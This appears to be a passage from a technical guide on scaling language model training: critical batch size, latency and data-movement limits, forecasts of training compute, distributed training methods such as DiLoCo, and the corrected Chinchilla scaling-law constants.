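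Bergsma and colleagues found that the number of tokens predicts the critical batch size consistently across models, whereas the loss does not. This revises one part of the earlier account by McCandlish and colleagues. They had found that the noise scale hardly depends on model size at equal loss, but they expected larger models to end up with larger noise scales because those models reach a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why model size matters little. Once a network is wide enough, and its settings scale properly with width, making it wider hardly changes how it learns from each step.

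A developer who is short of time can train a smaller model on more text, because it can use larger batches and each of its steps takes less arithmetic. Bergsma and colleagues found that a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter gave a better combination of loss, time and compute than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, when both used large batches.

### Three definitions of the same limit

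Studies define the critical batch size differently, and the choice of definition can change the result by a factor of five. McCandlish et al. and Bergsma et al. define it as the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Zhang et al. use the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if steps fell in exact proportion to batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora et al., 2025) uses the largest batch that matches the loss of smaller ones. The last column of the table applies each definition to the example.

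| Study | Where the threshold lies | Extra tokens at the threshold | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCandlish and colleagues, Bergsma and colleagues | Twice the minimum steps and tokens | 100% | 16 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% above proportional scaling | 20% | about 3.2 million |
| Merrill and colleagues | Loss within 0.01 of smaller batches after 2 billion tokens | not fixed | no direct conversion |

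The factor of five follows from the formula E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit), because 20% extra tokens means B/B_crit is 0.2. The example's original batch of 4 million tokens is a quarter of the critical batch size by the doubling definition, so it is already past the 20% threshold. The conversion is not exact, because Zhang and colleagues measure the 20% from a real batch of 256 passages, not from the theoretical minimum. Their formula gives the 20% batch size as B_crit/5 plus 1.2 times that starting batch. In small runs, the added term is large enough that multiplying their figures by five overestimates B_crit.

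The matching-loss definition can fall at different points on the curve, depending on how long the test lasts and how large a difference in loss counts as a match. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily, and it is about as large as the differences between their finished models.

### Measuring the limit during a run

Merrill and colleagues developed their method because they doubted that gradient noise was a reliable guide to batch size for language models. The derivation of the gradient noise scale assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The simple version of the noise scale also assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

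They measured the limit directly instead. Starting from a saved copy of a partly trained model, they continued training with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each and looked for the batch size at which the loss began to get worse. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k, the usual rule for Adam. They repeated the measurement at many points in the training of two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

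The critical batch size followed a similar path in both models. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 passages, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it did not follow the same path. A developer who relied on the noise scale would have greatly underestimated how many chips could help.

Because the limit is low at first, a batch that suits most of the run can be too large early on. Batch size warmup avoids this by starting small and increasing the batch as the limit rises. Merrill and colleagues tested it on the 1-billion-parameter model, with about 608 billion tokens of main training and 50 billion in a final phase. The warmup run doubled its batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They compared it with two runs at a constant batch size.

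| Run | Batch (tokens) | Steps saved | Final loss | Error on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 4.2 million | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Batch size warmup | 4.2, then 8.4, then 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| Large batch | 16.8 million | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The warmup run took 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss from the same number of tokens. If the cluster grew with the batch, training would take a little over half as long and use the same number of chip-hours. A cluster of fixed size would save less time, because its chips would have less work per step during the long early phase.

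The results on tasks are less favourable. The last column shows the prediction error, in bits per byte, on the correct answers to sets of questions, and the small batch had the lowest error. The differences are small, and with one run of each kind they may be due to chance. The constant large batch saved three quarters of the steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 above that of the small batch. That may mean the limit was less strict than the measurements suggested, or that the small-batch run did not have the best learning rate. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, point out that the critical batch size does not tell a developer which learning rate to use. In their tuning runs, the square-root rule needed a small correction.

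### How the batch should change as training proceeds

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the best batch schedule depends on how they lower it. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives this relationship from convex optimisation theory, which assumes a loss surface with a single valley. Real networks don't have such a surface, but the resulting formula still predicted their loss curves closely after the opening phase. For a fixed amount of data and number of steps, a constant learning rate calls for a batch that grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, a constant batch is best.

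In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the schedules improved compute efficiency by 6% to 15%. The advantage disappeared when training was done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. It also shrinks as the average batch gets larger, so a developer who already uses very large batches would gain only modestly from a better schedule.

Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that the original tradeoff fails when the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, as it now does in many large projects. According to the tradeoff, a larger batch always needs more tokens to reach the same loss. In their experiments, with models of up to 1 billion parameters, larger batches needed more tokens at first but fewer later in training. They propose two other limits on batch size, the minimum that can reach a given loss and the optimum that reaches it with the fewest tokens. Both rise as training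 proceeds.

Their result is a warning for anyone who applies the formula to a run in progress. But they used the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas the tradeoff assumes the best rate for each. If the rate is too high for a small batch, noise keeps pushing the parameters off course and the loss stops falling. Some of the crossing may therefore come from the fixed learning rate rather than from a fault in the tradeoff.

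However, independent evidence suggests that very small batches waste data. The loss gets worse below a certain batch size, although the tradeoff formula implies that a batch of a single example is the most data-efficient. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) models this with a formula that has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. With a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch lowers the batch-size term but raises the steps term, because the run has fewer steps. The loss is therefore lowest at an intermediate batch size. Fitted to 246 training results, the formula gives a best batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. As in the work on the critical batch size, the best size doesn't depend on model size.

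For the example's 1.4 trillion tokens, this comes to 5 million tokens per batch, close to the 4 million it uses. Two other published formulas that Schaipp lists give about 3 million and 20 million, so such predictions are rough. But Schaipp estimates that a developer can choose any batch size within a roughly fourfold range around the optimum and waste no more than 5% of the compute. Above that range, larger batches shorten training but require more tokens.

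### Optimizers that permit larger batches

The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Shallue and colleagues found that gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one, could use much larger batches than plain gradient descent.

It can be hard to tell how much of a speedup is due to the optimizer. In 2019, researchers introduced an optimizer called LAMB and used it to cut the training time of BERT, a Google language model, from three days to 76 minutes. They used batches of about 4 million tokens, while BERT's original developers had used 65,000 for most of the run. Bergsma and colleagues estimate from their own formula that BERT's critical batch size was about 12 million tokens. If so, most of the room for larger batches existed before LAMB, and the new optimizer helped mainly by keeping training stable.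 The LAMB researchers also saw no further speedup when they went from 8 million to 17 million tokens, which fits the estimate.

The leading candidate now is Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across directions. Schaipp cites 2025 work by the company Essential AI that found Muon allows larger batches, but he based his own formula on runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Large projects have certainly moved to larger batches. Li and colleagues collected the batch sizes of well-known models. GPT-3 used 3.2 million tokens per batch in 2020, and the largest Llama 3 model ended with 16 million. Kimi K2, trained with a version of Muon, used 67 million throughout, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro went up to 94 million. The newer models also trained on far more text, which raises the limit with any optimizer, so we can't tell from these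 figures how much Muon contributed.

A better optimizer can also save time without a larger batch or more chips. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a modified Muon that was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline in the largest runs.

### How many steps the run still needs

The example's critical batch size of 16 million tokens is probably cautious. Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives about 38 million when extrapolated to 1.4 trillion training tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' formula gives about 57 million after conversion to the doubling definition. With these values, ten times the chips and batches of 40 million tokens would give a speedup of 5.4 or 6.3 instead of 3.6.

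Both figures extrapolate the formulas well beyond the evidence. Bergsma and colleagues compared batch sizes only in runs of up to 194 billion tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' longest runs used about 25 billion. The 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured came from longer training, but their definition is stricter. A forecaster could reasonably take 3.6 as a low estimate and 5 to 6 as a more likely one, before any loss from communication. A short test of several batch sizes on the actual model would be more useful than any of these formulas.

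Larger batches cannot keep training time constant as the amount of data grows. If the critical batch size rises with the number of tokens to the power of 0.46, ten times the data allows a batch 2.9 times larger. A run at that batch size then needs about 3.5 times as many steps, which must run one after another. More chips can shorten the run only by making each step faster, and network delays limit how fast a step can be.

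## Find the shortest time the run could take

Even with unlimited chips, the 70-billion-parameter model would take some minimum time to train, because its steps and layers must run in order and chips that share a layer need time to exchange results. Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic, but the chips still have to wait for these exchanges.

### The minimum time for one step

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find the minimum by counting the calculations that must follow one another. In their simplified network, every layer has two matrix multiplications. The forward pass has to finish both before it can go on to the next layer, and the backward pass has to do two more on the way back. (The backward pass also computes the gradients for the layer's own parameters, but no other layer has to wait for those.) One training step therefore contains a chain of four multiplications per layer:

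minimum step time = 4 × layers × latency

Latency here means the shortest possible time for one multiplication and the exchange of its results between chips. The researchers measured that a multiplication on an A100 GPU takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, however little arithmetic it contains, because starting a calculation takes time. Sending a single message over InfiniBand, a network common in large clusters, takes about 1 microsecond, and combining results among the eight GPUs of one machine takes about 10 microseconds. The researchers allow 9 microseconds for the multiplication and the exchange together.

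With 80 layers, each step of the example run takes at least 4 × 80 × 9 microseconds, or 2.9 milliseconds. The 350,000 steps take at least 1,008 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

The 1,000 chips take 4.2 seconds per step, nearly 1,500 times the 2.9-millisecond minimum set by latency, so latency does not limit a run of this size. To reach that minimum, the developer would need about 1.5 million chips working at full useful speed, each processing fewer than three tokens of the batch. Other losses would slow the run long before that. For example, the fixed share of 11% assumed earlier comes to 0.46 seconds per step, about 160 times the latency minimum.

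The 17-minute minimum may be somewhat too low. Real layers also contain attention, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens, which adds multiplications to the chain. Epoch AI also notes that with some common software, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of machines that exchange results. But even a minimum of two hours would not matter to a developer whose run takes days.

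### The largest model that fits into three months

Latency matters more for larger models because they need more steps. The bound on model size follows in three steps:

1. According to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with N parameters should train on about 20N tokens. With a batch of B tokens, that takes 20N/B steps.
2. Each step takes at least 4 × layers × latency, so the run takes at least 80 × N × layers × latency ÷ B.
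3. The run has to finish within the available time, t_train. Solving for N gives:

N ≤ t_train × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI applies this to a network with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a run of three months, or 7.9 million seconds, can fit at most 1.8 billion steps and 7.3 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that gives 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

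Latency limits the number of training tokens, not the size of the model. A developer could exceed 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by training a larger model on the same 7.3 quadrillion tokens, but that model would have too little data for its size and would use the compute inefficiently. Developers commonly train smaller models on more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. This lowers the limit on compute, since the same compute then requires more steps.

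The limit is very sensitive to the assumptions because compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Halving the latency doubles the size of the largest model and quadruples the compute. If one input is wrong by a factor of three, the limit moves by a factor of nine. In a 2024 analysis of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP.

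### When data movement makes training inefficient

Spending more money can't overcome the latency limit with the same hardware and training method. But training becomes inefficient at a much smaller scale, around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips can't get data fast enough to keep working.

An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Large matrix multiplications have enough arithmetic to fill that time because they use each number many times. Small ones don't, because arithmetic shrinks faster than data does. Halving every side of two square matrices cuts the data to a quarter and the arithmetic to an eighth. With 8-bit numbers, memory speed starts to limit an H100 when the sides are shorter than about 900. The links between chips are slower than the memory, so they start to limit it at larger sizes.

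Engineers have to cut larger training runs into smaller pieces. A model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute, so it needs a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months. If the batch stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for clusters of eight-GPU machines. For each size of run, their program searched for the fastest combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. They counted scaling as efficient until utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s this happened at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model of about 15 trillion parameters. The older A100s scaled efficiently up to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed had increased more from the A100 to the H100 than the speed of memory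 and links had.

Beyond this threshold, extra chips still shorten training but make it increasingly expensive, because utilisation falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the fourth root, 16 times as many chips would run at half the utilisation and make training eight times faster. At the latency limit, adding chips would not make training any faster.

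### Larger batches move both limits

A larger batch gives every chip more work per step and reduces the number of steps. In the simplified formulas, the efficiency threshold and the latency limit both grow with the square of the batch size. A batch ten times larger would raise the efficiency threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP and the latency limit from 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³³ FLOP, if the model still learns as much from each token.

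The estimates therefore depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. In their main simulations, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let it grow with the cube root of model size. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues, published only days earlier, imply faster growth. When Epoch AI used this faster growth in the same model, the efficiency threshold rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper relationship from the Chinese company DeepSeek would raise it to 3 × 10³³, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that "rather optimistic".

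The higher threshold of 3 × 10³⁰ now looks more plausible than the original, because Bergsma and colleagues later confirmed the faster growth. Developers also now use batches much larger than the 4 million tokens in the simplified calculation. However, a compute-optimal model with 15 trillion parameters would need 300 trillion training tokens, about 1,500 times as many as the longest run in which Bergsma and colleagues compared batch sizes. Nobody has published evidence that the relationship holds that far.

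### Testing the forecast for 2027

In late 2024, Epoch AI predicted that training runs would reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in "around 3 years". It started from a largest known run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed growth of four to five times a year. These figures imply a slightly later date, between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. The threshold was 400 times as large as that run, and growth of that size takes 3.7 years at five times a year or 4.3 years at four times.

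At the end of 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have probably used more. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the year's largest pretraining run. Both are outsiders' estimates based on how many chips the companies have.

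The number of chips in OpenAI's latest large run suggests a similar figure. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to train on more than 100,000 GPUs. These were NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs, each with the peak speed of about 2.5 H100s. OpenAI has not said how long the run took, but if the GPUs ran for three months at the example's useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, they did about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

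The largest data centre could support a much bigger run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. In three months, at the same useful speed, it could do:

1.5 million × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed of the chips, the total could be about 9.5 × 10²⁷.

| Run or cluster | Compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 2 × 10²⁸ |
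|---|---|---|
| Largest known run, late 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 400 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, if it took three months | 8 × 10²⁶ | 25 times |
| Largest pretraining run of 2026, Nesov's estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 15 times |
| All of Colossus 2 for three months, 16-bit | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |
| All of Colossus 2 for three months, 8-bit | 9.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 times |

No company is likely to give a whole site of this size to one run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the site. Chips also have to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that tying up around half of the company's GPUs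 for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". As a result, training runs have grown more slowly than the computing power available for them, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out.

The forecast's date has not yet passed, but 2028 now looks more likely than 2027. At growth of five times a year, training runs would take another 1.7 years to get from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to the threshold, and Nesov also expects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. The data centres should be ready by then. A three-month run of that size needs about 6.3 million H100-equivalents with 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.2 million with 8-bit. Epoch AI finds that the largest single site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it expects two sites of 3.5 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents between November 2027 and January 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today's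 largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, had projected a similar capacity, with one site managing over 225 runs of GPT-4's size per month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that is 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

Training runs may not lose efficiency at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as predicted, though, because that threshold is based on hardware and batch sizes that are already out of date. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated machines that connected 8 GPUs with fast links, whereas current NVIDIA racks connect 72. With Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes, the threshold rises to 15 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Epoch AI found that electricity would probably run short first, followed by chips.

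The simulation assumes that chips never fail and that engineers always find the best way to divide the work, so real clusters can lose efficiency below the threshold. Fernandez and colleagues measured clear losses on real clusters of only 2,048 GPUs. A forecaster should treat the threshold as the point where even good engineering can no longer keep a cluster efficient.

### How long a run is worth continuing

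A developer who reaches these limits could train for longer. In the simplified formulas, both limits grow with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could use nine times as much compute as a three-month run before it became inefficient. If the developer of the example model were willing to wait almost nine months, 65 chips would be enough.

Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. But methods and chips improve during a long run, so one that starts a year before the release date mostly uses year-old methods and hardware. Starting later leaves less time to train, but each day of training achieves more.

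A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose the release date is fixed, the run lasts d years, and progress multiplies what a dollar of training achieves by eᵍ per year. The result of the run is then proportional to

d × e^(−g × d)

which is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training 3 times as effective each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together that is a factor of 4.05, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

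Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the best length of a run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is this wide mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. The formula would give less than 6 months if algorithms improved sixfold each year, and about 12 months if they only doubled. Developers can also add new chips mid-run, so they have less need to wait for better hardware than the formula assumes. Counting only progress in algorithms gives a best length of about 11 months.

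On current trends, the largest runs will reach the optimal length around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Until then, longer runs provide part of the growth in compute. If total compute grows fivefold each year and training time grows 1.4-fold, cluster speed has to grow only 3.6-fold. Once training times stop rising, clusters would have to become five times faster each year to maintain that growth. Developers would need to buy chips sooner or combine several sites, and each run would have to divide its work among more chips. Otherwise, training compute would grow more slowly.

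### Faster links

Faster links help most if they carry more data per second and also deliver it with less delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated both improvements for H100s, with a tenfold cut in all delays and with a network that connects the whole cluster at the speed of NVLink, the fast connection inside one machine.

| Hardware | End of efficient scaling, three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
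| H100 cluster as sold in 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

Either improvement alone raises the threshold by a factor of 5 to 20, and the two together raise it by a factor of 2,500. Larger NVLink groups are a step towards the third row of the table. Progress on delays is less certain. Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think latency can be reduced about tenfold at most without a fundamentally new technology, because the total delay would then be only a few times longer than a single access to a chip's own memory.

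They calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Most of this extra room is of no use until computing gets cheaper.

### Wider and shallower models

A network with half as many layers needs half as many serial multiplications per step. Wider layers can keep the number of parameters the same, and their larger matrices are easier to divide among chips. For a fixed batch size, halving the depth doubles the size of the largest model that latency allows and quadruples its training compute.

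Developers have usually made larger models deeper as well as wider. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate from the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained that the number of layers grows as the parameter count to the power of 0.27. Their formula gives about 75 layers for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 770 for one with 400 trillion. The calculation for 400 trillion parameters can use 120 layers only because it also keeps the batch at 4 million tokens. In the full simulation, the layer count and batch size both grow, and their effects roughly cancel.

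It is uncertain how much quality a model loses by being shallow. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their depths were the best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the question. A shallow network does fewer calculations in sequence for each token, which may make some problems harder for it. Epoch AI therefore considers larger batches a more plausible way to get past the latency limit than shallower models.

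### Several sites and less frequent communication

A developer can spread a training run over several sites when one site has too little power or too few chips. Epoch AI believes Google probably did this for Gemini Ultra, and estimated that by 2030 a company could combine 2 to 45 gigawatts across the United States, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts on a single campus.

Ordinary data parallelism can work between sites, because they only need to exchange gradients once per step. In the example, the gradients are 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and sending them every 4.2 seconds requires a connection of about 270 gigabits per second in each direction. Epoch AI expected large data centres to have connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, at least 15,000 times as much, and calculated that these could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Distance adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds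 per 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. If two sites were 1,000 kilometres apart, the delay would add half an hour to the 17-minute minimum but hardly anything to a run of 17 days. Tensor parallelism between the same sites would add 1.6 seconds to every step, because the chips would have to exchange results four times per layer.

Developers without such connections can have their chips communicate less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for a few hundred steps on its own share of the data. The groups then average their parameter changes, use a second optimizer to apply the average to the shared model, and start again from the result. In the original experiments, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less often.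 For the example model, one exchange every 500 steps would need a connection of about half a gigabit per second.

Those first experiments used models of at most a few hundred million parameters. The company Prime Intellect used the method in late 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines in several countries. In 2025, Google researchers introduced Streaming DiLoCo, which sends the parameters in portions so that the chips can keep training during the exchange. All these models are far smaller than those for which data movement is expected to become a serious problem.

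DiLoCo reduces how much data has to travel between groups, but it doesn't remove the serial minimum. Each group still has to do its own steps in order and pass every token through all the layers. The run gets shorter only because several groups process different data at the same time, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. Google researchers reported in 2025 that DiLoCo worked best with larger batches than ordinary training. If that also holds for much larger models, DiLoCo would raise the latency limit as well as save bandwidth.

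## Work out what a larger training run would gain

The 10,000-chip cluster can run for the original 17 days and train a larger model on more text, instead of finishing the old run sooner. If its chips stay as busy as before, they do about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as many as in the first run. Scaling laws predict how much lower the loss would be, but it is harder to predict how much more the model could do.

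### How to divide the extra compute

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so ten times the compute allows ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or any pair of increases that multiply to ten. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. Ten times the compute would then be best used to train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text.

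Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Part of the disagreement arises because Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts, and embeddings make up a large share of a small model. They also planned most of their runs for the same number of steps, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues adjusted the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests how much the results of Hoffmann and colleagues change when the analysis changes, and confirms their advice.

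Under the equal-growth rule, the parameter count and the number of training tokens are each multiplied by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. The model grows from 70 billion to 221 billion parameters, and the training data grows from 1.4 trillion to 4.4 trillion tokens.

### The loss formula and its corrected constants

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the final loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

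L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and data grow.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the original paper's two other methods also gave about 20. The old confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have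 required about 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla team had done fewer than 500.

One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program averaging the errors instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

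| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Implied tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

With the corrected constants, the example's model term is 482.01 ÷ (70 billion)^0.3478 = 0.081, and its data term is 2,085.43 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.3658 = 0.075. Their unrounded sum, the reducible loss, is 0.157, and the total loss is 1.974.

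The example's division of compute between parameters and tokens is already close to the best one, so shifting compute from one to the other would gain little. At the best division, 1% more parameters lowers the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. In the example, 1% more parameters lowers the loss by about 1% of α times the model term, or 0.00028. For 1% more tokens, the reduction is about 1% of β times the data term, which is also 0.00028 to within rounding error.

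### What the example gains

The table applies the corrected formula to the original run and to four larger ones.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5 times the compute, divided equally | 157 billion | 3.1 trillion | 0.118 | 1.935 |
| 10 times the compute, divided equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
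| 10 times the compute, all for parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.112 | 1.929 |
| 10 times the compute, all for data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.114 | 1.931 |

Ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss. The total loss falls by only 0.053, or less than 3%, because the irreducible loss E makes up most of it. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Each further tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

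The fivefold row shows the effect of lost efficiency. Suppose the developer rents ten times the chips but gets only five times the useful compute, because the chips spend half their time waiting. The reducible loss then falls by a quarter instead of a third. The developer still pays for all 10,000 chips and loses half of the compute, but gets about three quarters of the improvement. The shortfall is this small because of diminishing returns, which are also why the whole tenfold increase reduces the loss so little.

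Fivefold is probably too pessimistic. The earlier estimates of lost efficiency were for finishing the old run faster. A larger run keeps chips busier because each token needs 3.2 times as much arithmetic and the usable batch grows with the amount of data, from 4 million tokens to about 7 million. If 0.46 seconds of every step stay fixed, as assumed earlier, a step takes about 2.5 seconds and the run takes 18.5 days instead of 17. In practice, the fixed part would be somewhat longer for the larger model.

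For one step of this size, the division between parameters and data makes little difference to the loss. If the developer followed the 2020 advice and trained 376 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, the reducible loss would be 0.105 instead of 0.104. The error wastes a lot of compute when it builds up over several such steps. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens, and its reducible loss by the formula is 0.182. A balanced model could have reached that loss with about half the compute.

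### How far to trust the prediction

The largest models in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens. The tenfold run has 14 times as many parameters and 9 times as many tokens, so its predicted loss is an extrapolation. The constants also apply only to one kind of network, one mixture of text and one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). A developer using different data would have to fit new constants.

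The least certain constant is E, which determines how much of the loss is reducible. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03. If the two predicted losses stayed the same, the tenfold run would remove 28% of the reducible loss with E 0.03 lower, and 42% with E 0.03 higher. When Schaipp fitted his own formula to a large set of training runs, the best value of E was close to zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly. He treats this as a fault of the fit.

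The fall in total loss is a safer figure to quote than the fall in reducible loss. It is 0.067 with Hoffmann and colleagues' uncorrected constants and 0.053 with the corrected ones, so even a badly fitted formula gives a similar answer. The choice of formula matters more. Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute has no irreducible term and makes loss proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute would lower the total loss by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to flatten eventually, but their models were too small to show where.

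*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change a paper's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. A developer about to spend ten times as much on training would do better to train a series of small models on the data it plans to use than to rely on published constants, including the corrected ones.

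### Why developers train smaller models for longer

The last row of the table is closer to what developers now do. A model that stays at 70 billion parameters and trains on 14 trillion tokens has a loss only 0.010 higher than the balanced model's. It is less than a third of the size, so generating each token takes less than a third of the arithmetic. For a company with many users, that saving soon outweighs the slightly higher loss.

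Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Even the 405-billion-parameter model was trained on 38 per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 for each parameter used for a given token.

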